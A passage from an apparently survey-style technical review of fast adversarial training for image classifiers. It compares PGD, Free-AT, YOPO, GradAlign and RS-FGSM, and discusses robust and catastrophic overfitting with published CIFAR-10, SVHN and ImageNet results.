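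Training with more than two attack steps also improves robustness on CIFAR-100. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, trained a wide residual network on it with PGD-2 and PGD-7. Robust accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 17.08% with two steps to 22.76% with seven, while clean accuracy fell from 67.94% to 59.87%. Training took 2,053 minutes with two steps and 5,157 with seven, compared with 811 for ordinary training. That is 2.5 and 6.4 times as long as ordinary training, somewhat below the 3 and 8 times we would expect from counting passes.

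None of these comparisons includes training with more than ten steps, so the evidence for stopping there is indirect. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 50.0% accuracy under the seven-step attack used in its training and 45.8% under 20 steps, so its training attack still missed some damaging perturbations. On the multi-step network of Mahdi and colleagues, however, increasing the attack from 40 steps to 1,000 lowered accuracy by only 0.13 points. Training with a few more than ten steps may bring small gains, but a much longer attack of the same kind would find few additional damaging perturbations.

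A badly chosen step size can cost more than a missing step. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained PGD-2 in three ways on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255:

- From zero, with steps of ε/2: 48.43% robust accuracy.
- From a random start, with steps of ε: 48.07%.
- From a random start, with steps of ε/2: 45.06%.

The last version may be weaker because its steps are too short for a random start. If the gradient keeps the same sign, two steps of ε/2 from zero end at the edge of the box. From a random start, they end at 0.75ε on average, because starts on the far side of zero fall short. The training examples are then milder than the budget allows. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also point to a three-step baseline in an earlier paper that reached only 32.51%, even under a weaker test attack than theirs. They suggest the baseline's step size as one likely reason.

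### Two steps against one step with a penalty

GradAlign's gradient penalty keeps one-step training from failing, but it takes about three times as much compute as FGSM. Two-step PGD (PGD-2) needs only 1.5 times as many passes as FGSM, so it is the obvious alternative. A later paper, *PGD-2 can be better than FGSM + GradAlign*, makes the case for it, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own figures at ε = 8/255 support the claim. PGD-2's accuracy under attack was 48.43% on CIFAR-10, against 47.58% for FGSM with GradAlign, and 47.28% on SVHN, against 42.08%.

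The CIFAR-10 lead is too small to be strong evidence. On 1,000 test images, 0.85 points is eight or nine images, and PGD-50-10 is not the strongest available test. AutoAttack lowered the measured accuracy of one of the study's one-step models by 2.3 points at this budget and another's by 3.0, so it could easily change the ranking of methods this close together. The SVHN lead is harder to dismiss. On both datasets, two-step training needs about half as much computation.

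At larger budgets the result reverses, because two-step training can collapse. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, PGD-2 averaged 9.92% with a standard deviation of 14 points across seeds, so some runs kept substantial robustness while others lost nearly all of it. FGSM with GradAlign averaged 28.88% with a standard deviation of 0.70. The pattern was the same on SVHN at 12/255, where PGD-2 averaged 14.30% and GradAlign averaged 24.04%.

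Combining the two methods raised robust accuracy to 29.80% on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 and to 31.26% on SVHN at 12/255. It brought no gain at 8/255, where PGD-2 had not collapsed. Two steps are therefore a good use of compute at the usual budget but unreliable at larger ones. Training with ten steps did not collapse at any of these budgets.

### Free-AT: one backward pass for both gradients

A backward pass through the network can give the gradient with respect to the weights and the gradient with respect to the input together. PGD-AT uses only one of them each time. "Free" adversarial training (Free-AT), which Shafahi and colleagues introduced, uses both. It sets δ to zero once, at the start of training, and then trains on each batch m times in a row:

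1. Run the network forward and backward once on x + δ, and keep both gradients.
2. Update the weights with the weight gradient.
3. Update the perturbation with the input gradient, δ ← clip(δ + ε·sign(g)).

After m replays of one batch, the next batch starts with the δ left over from it, even though the images are different. Teymourian and colleagues explain that this is justified because some perturbations fool a network on many different images. The trainer divides the number of epochs by m to keep the total number of updates the same as in ordinary training.

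Free-AT differs from PGD in two ways that weaken the search. The weights change after every step, so the attack never takes several steps against the same network. Each step is also as long as the perturbation budget. In the one-dimensional example, with the weights held fixed, Free-AT would jump from 0 to 8, back to 0 and then to 8 again, with a loss of 0 every time.

The original results on CIFAR-10 were nevertheless impressive. They come from a wide residual network at ε = 8/255.

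| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD-20 | Training time, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free-AT, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 |
| Free-AT, m = 4 | 87.83% | 41.15% | 800 |
| Free-AT, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| Free-AT, m = 10 | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 |
| PGD-7 | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

With eight replays, Free-AT reached slightly higher robust accuracy than PGD-7 in about a seventh of the training time. On CIFAR-100, its robust accuracy was 25.88%, compared with 22.76% for PGD-7.

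The CIFAR-10 comparison made Free-AT look better than it should have, because the PGD-7 entry was the public model of Mądry and colleagues, and later work showed that their recipe produces a considerably more robust network if training stops earlier. In 2020, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained both kinds of model themselves. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Free-AT with eight replays kept 45.90% accuracy under PGD-50-10, against 50.04% for PGD-10 training. Its clean accuracy was also lower, at 77.92% against 81.88%.

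Two-step PGD (PGD-2) is the more informative comparison with Free-AT because the two methods used about the same amount of computation. Free-AT ran for 96 epochs with one pass per update, and PGD-2 ran for 30 epochs with three, for totals of 96 and 90 passes over the data. PGD-2 was 2.5 points more robust and 4.2 points more accurate on clean images.

Free-AT is also less stable. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy was 0.00%. On SVHN at 8/255, it varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 12.3 points. At 12/255, all five networks gave the same label to every image.

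Researchers still use it when saving compute matters more than the last few points of accuracy. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) trains its robust models this way, and Teymourian and colleagues include it as a baseline with eight replays.

### YOPO: repeating only the first layer

YOPO, short for "you only propagate once", is a 2019 method by Dinghuai Zhang and colleagues that saves computation in a different place. By the chain rule, the input gradient is

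∇ₓL = J(x + δ)ᵀp

where p is the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's output, and J holds the derivatives of that output with respect to the input. Computing p requires a pass through the whole network, while J involves only the first layer. YOPO computes p once, holds it fixed for several updates of δ, and then computes it afresh. YOPO-5-3 does five full passes with three perturbation updates after each, for 15 updates in all. It also collects the weight gradients from the full passes and applies them once the attack has finished, which saves the separate pass that PGD-AT needs.

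The updates between full passes take little compute, but they are only as accurate as the fixed p. If the first layer is a convolution with no nonlinearity, J is the same everywhere in the box, so these updates all point the same way and, apart from clipping, amount to one longer step. They add no information about how the rest of the network responds to the new δ.

YOPO's reported results are modest and show no clear advantage over simpler methods. Andriushchenko and Flammarion list accuracies of 44.72% for YOPO-5-3 and 38.18% for YOPO-3-5 on CIFAR-10 under a single 20-step attack. In their own tests, FGSM from a random start kept 45.10% under the stronger PGD-50-10, with less computation. Differences in network size and training set-up make these results hard to compare. Shafahi and colleagues cite 47.98% for YOPO-5-3 on a wide residual network, and Free-AT reached 48.03% when they trained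 it on the same architecture with the same batch size.

### Varying the strength of the attack

Extra attack steps might also be more useful at some stages of training than at others. *On the convergence and robustness of adversarial training* (2019) proposed starting with FGSM and switching to multi-step PGD later, on the grounds that the inner maximisation needs an accurate solution mainly towards the end of training. The later the switch, the more computation this saves. Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that in the worst case the schedule requires as much computation as using PGD-AT throughout.

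The perturbation budget ε can also change during training. On SVHN, Andriushchenko and Flammarion raised it from zero to its full value over the first five epochs, because training at full strength from the start could produce a network that gives every image the same label.

Other methods vary the attack from picture to picture, and their designers disagree about which pictures need the strongest attacks. Wang and Liu (2025) describe several in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*. GAIRAT gives more weight to pictures near the boundary between classes, while MMA adapts ε for each picture, using smaller perturbations on the hard ones. ReBAT treats training as a contest between trainer and attacker, and restores the balance between them by strengthening the attack or restricting the trainer.

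In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of weakening the attack on some training pictures. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT for 100 epochs at ε = 8/255. A picture counted as a boundary sample if the network classified it correctly but a perturbation of no more than 0.8/255 could change its prediction. They then cut the perturbations to 0.8/255, or to zero, for one group of pictures at a time. Weakening the attack on boundary samples barely changed the network's robustness, and a suitable setting raised clean accuracy. Weakening it on the other pictures made the network much less robust.

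This counts against spending extra attack steps on the pictures closest to the boundary. Wang and Liu reach a compatible conclusion by comparing the logits for clean and perturbed pictures. In a PGD-AT network, the logits changed less when the attack succeeded than when it failed. They infer that the network has already learned the hard pictures too thoroughly and that the boundary is in the wrong place. Another possible explanation is that the network gives small logits to pictures it classifies with low confidence, and small logits have less room to change however well the network has learned the picture.

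### Robust overfitting

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that the length of training can affect robustness more than the choice of attack. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100. It then fell to 48.6%, while the loss on adversarial training examples kept falling. They named this robust overfitting. In ordinary training, test performance usually keeps improving or at least holds steady.

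Rice and colleagues found the same decline on four datasets.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Loss, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

The 8.2-point loss on CIFAR-10 is about five times the 1.6 points that Andriushchenko and Flammarion gained there by going from two steps to ten. Their runs lasted only 30 epochs, with a learning rate that rose and then fell, and they suggest such a schedule can act as a form of early stopping.

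Robust overfitting is gradual, unlike catastrophic overfitting, and it also affects FGSM training and TRADES. Changing the learning-rate schedule or the size of the network did not remove it. Smoother schedules gave smoother curves with the same decline and a lower best robust accuracy. Wider networks were more robust at their best, but they still lost much of that robustness by the end of training.

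### Early stopping and weight averaging

Early stopping keeps the weights from the epoch in which the network was most robust. To choose that epoch without using the test set, Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 images from the CIFAR-10 training set, attacked them with PGD during training, and kept the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on them. For a ResNet-18, this checkpoint had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set, so a small validation set was enough to get almost all of the benefit.

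Much of the apparent progress of several methods over PGD-AT came from comparing their best checkpoints with PGD-AT's last one. TRADES had reported 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues stopped PGD-AT at its best test result, it reached 57.7% with the same architecture and the same 20-step attack.

They also tried the usual remedies for overfitting on the ResNet-18, and trained each version to the end:

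- Penalties on the size of the weights gave final robust accuracies of 47.0% and 44.8%, depending on the norm.
- Cutout, which blanks out part of each picture, gave 51.2%.
- Mixup, which trains on blends of two pictures, gave 50.9%.
- Adding 500,000 unlabelled pictures, with labels supplied by an ordinary classifier, gave 52.9% on average.

None of these beat the 53.1% robust accuracy from early stopping alone. Combining early stopping with the extra images did help, and the best checkpoint reached 59.8%. That figure is probably inflated, because robust accuracy in this run fluctuated by about four points between epochs.

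Weight averaging is aimed at this sort of fluctuation. The trainer keeps a second copy of the weights, θ̄, and updates it after each step of the optimiser:

θ̄ ← βθ̄ + (1 − β)θ

Adversarial training updates only θ, and the evaluator tests θ̄. Keeping θ̄ takes extra memory but no extra gradient passes. With β = 0.999, the average mostly reflects the last 1,000 updates, or about two and a half epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128. Averaging over that period partly cancels random movements of the weights. Stochastic weight averaging is a related method that weights a series of checkpoints equally. Wang and Liu's KD+SWA uses it to smooth the weights and uses distillation, in which the network learns from another model's softened outputs, to smooth the logits. Because KD+SWA combines both techniques, its results alone cannot show how much the averaging contributes.

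A running average follows the weights with a delay, so it can't by itself prevent a decline that continues for dozens of epochs. With β = 0.999, weights from the most robust epoch would contribute almost nothing to the average ten epochs later. A longer average would retain more of them, but it would also include more of the early, less robust weights. Validation-based early stopping is therefore still useful with averaging, and it works as easily on θ̄ as on θ.

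## Why single-step training collapses

A network trained with a one-step attack can lose all of its robustness within one epoch, whereas robust overfitting takes dozens of epochs to lower robust accuracy by several points. Wong and colleagues named this sudden collapse catastrophic overfitting in 2020 and suggested that it was why earlier attempts at FGSM training had failed.

### What the training curves show

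Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded a typical case while training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 8/255. For most of the run, the network's average loss under PGD was at most 5% above its loss under FGSM, so the one-step attack was finding perturbations almost as damaging as PGD's. Around epoch 23 of 30, test accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while test accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

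The collapse looks like a large improvement if robustness is measured only against the training attack, and clean accuracy doesn't reveal it either. One collapsed network that Wong and colleagues trained had 85.18% clean accuracy but 0.00% accuracy under PGD-50-10.

The timing of the collapse varies with the training set-up. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) reports it at epoch 13 of a 200-epoch run. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports it between epochs 19 and 21 with three seeds. Pan saved one of these networks every 25 batches and found that the steep part of the fall lasted only 75 batches. The perturbation budget also matters. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found little difference between one-step and multi-step training on CIFAR-10 up to 6/255, and their FGSM training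 on ImageNet did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255.

Catastrophic overfitting differs from robust overfitting, in which a model is more robust on training images than on test images. A model that overfits catastrophically still resists the single-step attack it was trained on, but its accuracy under PGD falls to zero even on training images. Wong and colleagues could therefore detect the collapse by running a five-step PGD attack on a single training batch.

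Stopping FGSM training at that point preserved 38.86% robust accuracy, but clean accuracy was only 71.14% because the collapse came before the network had finished learning. Robust overfitting can still occur when the collapse is prevented. With GradAlign, FGSM training ran for up to 200 epochs without collapsing, but runs longer than 30 epochs ended slightly less robust.

Wong and colleagues first blamed the collapse on a lack of variety in the training examples. FGSM from a zero start changes each coordinate by −ε, 0 or ε, and they suggested that the network becomes robust only to those values. As evidence, they showed that PGD perturbations against a collapsed network tended to lie further inside the box than those against a network that had not collapsed. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's corner-only PGD-10 is a strong counterexample, because it produced a robust network without any perturbations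 from inside the box.

### Loss of local linearity

FGSM finds the worst perturbation in the box if the input gradient is the same everywhere in it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how nearly this holds with a quantity they call gradient alignment:

alignment = E[ cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η)) ], with η drawn uniformly from the box

The value is 1 if the gradient points the same way at the image and at every nearby point, and close to 0 if the gradients are nearly at right angles. During the collapse it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. The FGSM and PGD perturbations also stopped pointing in similar directions.

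Alignment is high before training. It was 0.85 in an untrained ResNet-18, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that it is at least 0.5 in a sufficiently wide single-layer convolutional network with random weights. This explains why FGSM training works at first. The attack is accurate on an untrained network and can become inaccurate only as training changes the weights.

A network with one convolutional layer and four filters, trained at ε = 10/255 to see which weights were responsible, collapsed in the same way as the ResNet. One filter had turned into a version of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that also amplifies fine noise, and its weights kept growing. Setting this filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse.

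A simplified calculation shows how one filter can do this. The output of the filter on each patch of the image goes through a ReLU, and a patch contributes to the gradient only where the ReLU is on. Suppose the ReLU is on for n₁ patches of the original image and n₂ patches of a noisy copy, with m patches in common. If all the contributions have the same size,

alignment = m / √(n₁n₂)

An ordinary filter that is on at 50 patches in each image, 48 of them shared, has an alignment of 0.96. The Laplace filter is off at most patches of the clean image, but small noise switches it on at nearly half of them. If it is on at 2 patches before the noise and 50 after, with 1 in common, its alignment is 1/√(2 × 50), or 0.1.

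The experiment shows that the collapse requires neither depth nor a very large number of weights. It does not identify the cause in larger networks, where Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not trace the collapse to a particular filter.

### Distortion along the attack direction

Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, examined the images on the line between an original image and its FGSM example. A collapsed network can classify both ends of this line correctly but misclassify a stretch in the middle. The loss in the earlier one-dimensional example has the same shape, with a peak that FGSM steps over.

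Kim and colleagues call this boundary distortion. To measure it, they take the pictures that the network classifies correctly at both ends of the line and calculate the share that it misclassifies at some point in between, testing 100 points per picture.

In a 200-epoch run of random-start FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, distortion appeared at epoch 22, just as accuracy under PGD-7 fell. The distortion disappeared around epoch 45, and the network recovered its robustness. Around epoch 71, distortion returned and the network collapsed permanently. Training with PGD-2 or TRADES produced no distortion.

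Kim and colleagues concluded that the fixed length of the perturbation causes the collapse. Their method tests several points along the attack direction and trains on the nearest one that changes the predicted label. This prevented the collapse in their runs, but the method's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 38.33%, six points below PGD-AT, according to results Pan takes from Pan and Yao's benchmark.

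Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also found distortion after FGSM training collapsed. FGSM perturbations did the most damage at about 20% of their full length. They then resumed training from just before the collapse and tested the network batch by batch:

- For the first 140 batches the network was robust, and longer FGSM perturbations did more damage than shorter ones.
- Between batches 140 and 392, PGD-10 accuracy fell to zero. FGSM perturbations of different lengths became about equally ineffective.
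- Only after batch 392 did short perturbations do more damage than long ones.

In this run, the distortion came after the loss of robustness. The two groups may disagree partly because they measure different things. Kim and colleagues count a picture if any of 100 points fools the network, while Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli compare average accuracy at fixed lengths, an average that changes only once many pictures fail at a similar distance.

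The collapse in their second experiment is harder to attribute to distortion. They trained a network with one step of DeepFool, an attack that moves each image just past a linear estimate of the decision boundary. At 8/255, the network lost its PGD-10 robustness between about epochs 36 and 65. Longer perturbations did more damage than shorter ones throughout, so there was no distortion. The attack became ineffective because its perturbations shrank.

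### Features in the data

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues (2023), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, induced the collapse by adding a pattern to each training image that depended on its label. The pattern made the images easier to classify but was not enough for robust classification by itself. Single-step training collapsed at much smaller perturbation budgets on the altered images than on the originals.

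The researchers' explanation is that the pattern gives the network a shortcut. They argue that the network learns to combine this easy pattern with the harder features that robustness requires, which makes the loss more curved, and that FGSM then stops finding the damaging perturbations. Because the researchers controlled the pattern, the experiment is direct evidence that the data can cause a collapse. An experiment with artificial patterns can't show whether natural photographs contain features that have the same effect.

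### The collapse as a backdoor

An attacker creates a backdoor by adding a pattern, called a trigger, to some of the training pictures. The trained network then gives the attacker's chosen label to any picture with the trigger. A related technique makes pictures "unlearnable" by adding a faint pattern that matches each picture's correct label, so that a network learns the pattern and little else. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, argue that catastrophic overfitting is a weak form of this second effect. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation can carry information about the label that a network could learn to use.

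Their main tests use ε = 16/255, twice the usual budget. In one, they kept a running average of the FGSM signs for each class and penalised perturbations that resembled their class average. Without the penalty, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with random-start FGSM finished training with 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack, and its best checkpoint reached only 12.63%. With the penalty, its final accuracy was 14.76%.

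Zhao and colleagues also found that collapsed networks had some weights far from their layer's average. Penalising these outliers prevented the collapse in all three runs, with a final AutoAttack accuracy of 15.70%. The same penalty helped an ordinary network learn from unlearnable pictures, which have a pattern added to prevent learning. With a pattern strength of 4/255, the penalty raised clean accuracy from 17.50% to 86.71%, but at 8/255 accuracy reached only 46.57%.

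These results show a useful similarity between the two problems, but the trigger is harder to find. Zhao and colleagues could distinguish the perturbations of different classes in a healthy network. After the collapse, the classes overlapped completely, whereas a strong class label in each perturbation should have kept them apart. They reply that the trigger is only a small part of the perturbation. FGSM perturbations within a class were also less alike than those of PGD, although PGD training didn't collapse. The penalties may therefore work by changing the loss surface more generally, without removing a trigger.

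After a network collapsed, one epoch of ordinary training on clean images could make adversarial training work again, though the collapse tended to recur. The recovery is consistent with the backdoor account.

### Drift in the weights

To find out where the weights go during the collapse, Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255, saving the current weights w and their running average w̄ (β = 0.9995) every 100 batches.

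In the 100 batches that contained the collapse, the current weights changed as follows:

| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between the FGSM and PGD-10 directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD-10 throughout, and the cosine stayed between 0.75 and 0.83. Pan had to recompute the statistics stored in the network's normalisation layers before testing the averaged weights, because the averaged network did no better than chance with the old statistics.

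Pan then tested networks on the straight line between the two sets of weights:

w(a) = w̄ + a(w − w̄), with a running from 0 to 1

Pan measured the training loss and PGD-10 accuracy along this line for 12 pairs of checkpoints, recomputing the training attack at every point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level and was no lower at the collapsed end. For the six pairs saved after the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69–77% of its value, with most of the drop beyond a = 0.6.

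Pan argues from this that the collapse is a drift of the weights along a direction in which the training loss is nearly flat. The gradient along that direction is close to zero, so the optimiser does not push the weights back, and the noise in its updates can carry them a long way. On this view, the network moves to a solution that is equally good for the training problem but happens not to be robust.

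However, the 7.5% change makes the loss look flatter than it is, because Pan trained with label smoothing of 0.4. This lowers the target for the right class from 100% to about 64%. With ten classes, the loss is then about 1.44 when the network matches its targets exactly and 2.30 when it guesses uniformly, so a 7.5% change is between an eighth and a fifth of that range. The jump in FGSM accuracy from 43.5% to 86.7% in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run also suggests that the collapse can make the training task easier.

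The explanation for why the average survives also has a gap. Pan states informally that the squared displacement of the current weights grows in proportion to the number of updates T, while that of their average shrinks in proportion to 1/T. These rates describe different kinds of movement. If the weights follow a random walk, the squared displacement of their average also grows, and is about a third of the weights' own. The average settles only if the weights fluctuate around a fixed point, and then the weights don't drift away.

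A simpler explanation is that the average moves slowly. With β = 0.9995, the latest 100 updates contribute only about 5% of it, so a collapse that lasts 75 batches would hardly change it. This explains the first few hundred batches but not what happens later. In 7 of the 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs that Pan examined from Pan and Yao's benchmark, the average stayed robust until training ended. In the other 4, it collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the current weights did. On CIFAR-100, the average eventually collapsed in all 9 runs with available curves.

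### Resetting the weights to their average

Pan's remedy is to replace the current weights with the average when robustness falls. After each epoch, the trainer measures PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out images. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its best so far, the trainer resets the weights (w ← w̄) and continues. Resets must be at least three epochs apart, and each run may have at most five.

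The threshold comes from earlier runs. Over 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while in the first bad epoch of every collapse it fell by at least 9.6 points. The timing can be critical. One run finished with an AutoAttack accuracy of 50.61% when the threshold was 8 points. With a threshold of 10, the reset came one epoch later, after the average had begun to deteriorate, and the run finished at 7.94%. Resetting at a fixed epoch, without measuring robustness, worked almost as well on the same run, at 49.99%, so the benefit comes from the average.

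Pan applied the rule to a new one-step method, which penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. The fast methods NuAT and LIET also penalise such differences. The table compares the new method's AutoAttack accuracy with that of the best earlier fast method and that of PGD-AT using averaged weights, both from Pan and Yao's benchmark.

| Dataset | Pan's method | Best earlier fast method | PGD-AT, averaged weights | Runs of Pan's method |
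|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.45% | 50.10% (NuAT) | 50.49% | 4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.15% | 26.64% (LIET) | 26.90% | 4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20.47% | 19.88% (LIET) | 19.77% | 3 |

These are strong results for a method that trained in 1.05 hours, compared with about 2 hours for PGD-AT. However, they provide little evidence about the effect of resetting, because the rule took effect in only one of the four CIFAR-10 runs and in none of the reported CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet runs. The scores on those two datasets therefore come entirely from the underlying method.

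On CIFAR-10, two of the four runs without the rule collapsed, to 7.57% and 7.48%, and none of the four runs with it did. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are still compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. The rule would also have missed one of the two collapses, because that network stayed robust on the held-out images but lost its robustness on the test images.

Resetting does not fix plain FGSM training, where it gave 38.34% under AutoAttack, about the same as the averaged FGSM network in the benchmark. Pan attributes this to drift in a consistent direction, which eventually shifts the average too. The new method's penalties are supposed to remove this bias, so resetting depends on them to work.

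The penalties need tuning for each dataset. Pan set one penalty's weight to 4.0 on CIFAR-10, 1.25 on CIFAR-100 and 1.0 on Tiny-ImageNet. With the CIFAR-10 value, AutoAttack accuracy was only 11.2% on CIFAR-100 and 7.8% on Tiny-ImageNet. Pan found the weights by trying several settings and reports AutoAttack scores for each. If Pan used those scores to choose the weights, that may have inflated the 0.25-point lead over PGD-AT on CIFAR-100.

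### Which explanations predict the collapse

Most of these accounts are compatible because they describe different parts of the same event. The weights move, the input gradients become misaligned with one another, and FGSM no longer finds the damaging perturbations. Boundary distortion is one form the resulting loss surface can take. It describes many collapsed networks well, but the DeepFool experiment rules it out as a general cause, and it does not reliably warn of collapse.

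Gradient direction comes closest to predicting when a collapse will happen. In Pan's batch-by-batch measurements, the cosine between the training attack and PGD fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before PGD-10 accuracy fell. That is less than one epoch, so a check at the end of each epoch can easily miss the warning. The once-per-epoch statistics Pan tried flagged only 3 of 11 collapses in advance. The gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy is no better a signal, since healthy runs can have gaps of 15 points.

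A weak multi-step attack can also be misleading. During the collapse, accuracy under PGD-3 rose to 86% while accuracy under PGD-10 fell. This is a reason to use more than the five steps in Wong and colleagues' check.

Pan could also roughly predict which images would lose their robustness first, because they tended to be those where the correct class had only a small lead over the others before the collapse. The median lead was 1.02 for images that failed early and 1.62 for the rest, and a second training run produced a similar order.

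The data-feature account instead predicts which conditions lead to a collapse. Adding a suitable pattern to the images makes one-step training collapse at a perturbation budget that was previously safe. The length of the attack step also matters. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli avoided the collapse at ε = 8/255 by shortening the FGSM step to 5/255 or less, but this meant training on weaker examples.

The backdoor account is less settled. Its penalties prevent the collapse, but they do not predict when it will happen, and the outlying weights may be only part of the change. When Pan restored the layers that accounted for most of the change, those in the top 20%, PGD-10 accuracy rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. The damage was spread widely in this deep network, whereas one filter caused most of it in the four-filter network.

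None of the explanations can predict before training which random seeds will fail. In Pan's experiments, even adding the batch-by-batch measurements changed which runs collapsed, because they altered the sequence of random numbers used in training.

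## Choosing where the attack starts

A one-step attack relies on the gradient at a single point, and on a collapsed network the original image is a bad place to measure it. Moving the starting point is the remedy that adds the least computation. Random starts made one-step training practical on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in 2020, and by 2022 stronger noise had extended it to 16/255.

### R+FGSM: a random step before the gradient

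Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, introduced the random start as a way to attack networks with masked gradients. They studied an ImageNet network, Inception v3, that other researchers had trained with a one-step attack called Step-LL, which moves each image towards the class with the lowest score. The loss curved so sharply next to each image that the gradient there gave little information about the rest of the box. R+FGSM therefore takes a small random step before it measures the gradient:

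x′ = x + α·sign(n), where n is normally distributed noise

x″ = x′ + (ε − α)·sign ∇ₓL(x′)

In their ImageNet tests, α was ε/2, so the noise moves every coordinate up or down by half the budget and the gradient step uses the other half. The two steps together cannot exceed ε, so the result needs no clipping to the budget.

The random step made the attack much stronger on the adversarially trained network. At ε = 16/256, plain Step-LL raised the error rate from 22.0% on clean images to 26.6%, and adding the random step raised it to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps reached 58.3%, so a random direction was a better first step than the gradient on this network. On an ordinary Inception v3, the two gradient steps were better, with an error rate of 86.3% compared with 80.0% for Step-LL with the random step.

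Training on R+FGSM examples was less successful. An MNIST network trained this way for 100 epochs kept over 90% accuracy under R+FGSM, but only 18.0% under a 20-step PGD attack.

### RS-FGSM and the six-minute result

Wong and colleagues changed both the noise and the step in their version, RS-FGSM. It draws each coordinate of the starting perturbation uniformly between −ε and ε, takes a gradient step of 1.25ε, and clips the result to the budget. Teymourian and colleagues still used these settings for their RS-FGSM baseline in 2026.

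They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs at ε = 8/255, testing several starts and step sizes. The last row shows their own PGD-7 training, which used the same speed-ups and ran for 40 epochs.

| Start | Step size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD-50-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Perturbation from the previous batch | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
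| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD-7 training | – | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The perturbation from the previous batch was computed for different images, so it carries little information about the new ones. Starting the attack from it still worked nearly as well as starting from random noise, and Wong and colleagues concluded that the benefit came from starting somewhere other than the image itself.

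The main result was a CIFAR-10 network with 45% accuracy under PGD-50-10 after 6 minutes of training on one consumer graphics card. On the same hardware, the 2017 method of Mądry and colleagues took about 83 hours to reach a similar accuracy. Most of this speed-up came from changes unrelated to the random start: a smaller network, half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls, which cut the number of epochs to 15. With the same changes, PGD-7 training also reached 45%, in 17.5 minutes, so the one-step attack itself made training 2.8 times as fast.

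Wong and colleagues also claimed that RS-FGSM was as effective as PGD training. On CIFAR-10, this held only in comparison with the 2017 PGD result of 45.8%. Their own PGD-7 network was 4.6 points more robust than their best one-step network.

The MNIST evidence for the claim is better. An exact verifier can prove that no perturbation in the box changes the label. On small networks at ε = 0.1, it proved 96.8% of test images safe for the one-step network and 96.7% for the PGD network, so gradient masking cannot explain the result. The verifier could not finish at ε = 0.3, the budget used in training. On ImageNet at 4/255, RS-FGSM reached 30.18% robust accuracy in 12 hours, while Free-AT reached 31.08% in 52 hours.

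### The collapse returns

RS-FGSM was unreliable outside these settings. *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* (2020) reports that it worked only with particular step sizes and that its success depended on the network architecture. Many of the networks trained for that paper learned to mask their gradients and had no robustness against gradient-free attacks.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that, on CIFAR-10, the random start raised the largest perturbation budget at which one-step training worked from 6/255 to 9/255. At 10/255, robust accuracy was 0% even with the random start. Early stopping recovered some of it, but at 16/255 the best RS-FGSM checkpoint had 22.24% robust accuracy, compared with 30.65% for PGD-10 training.

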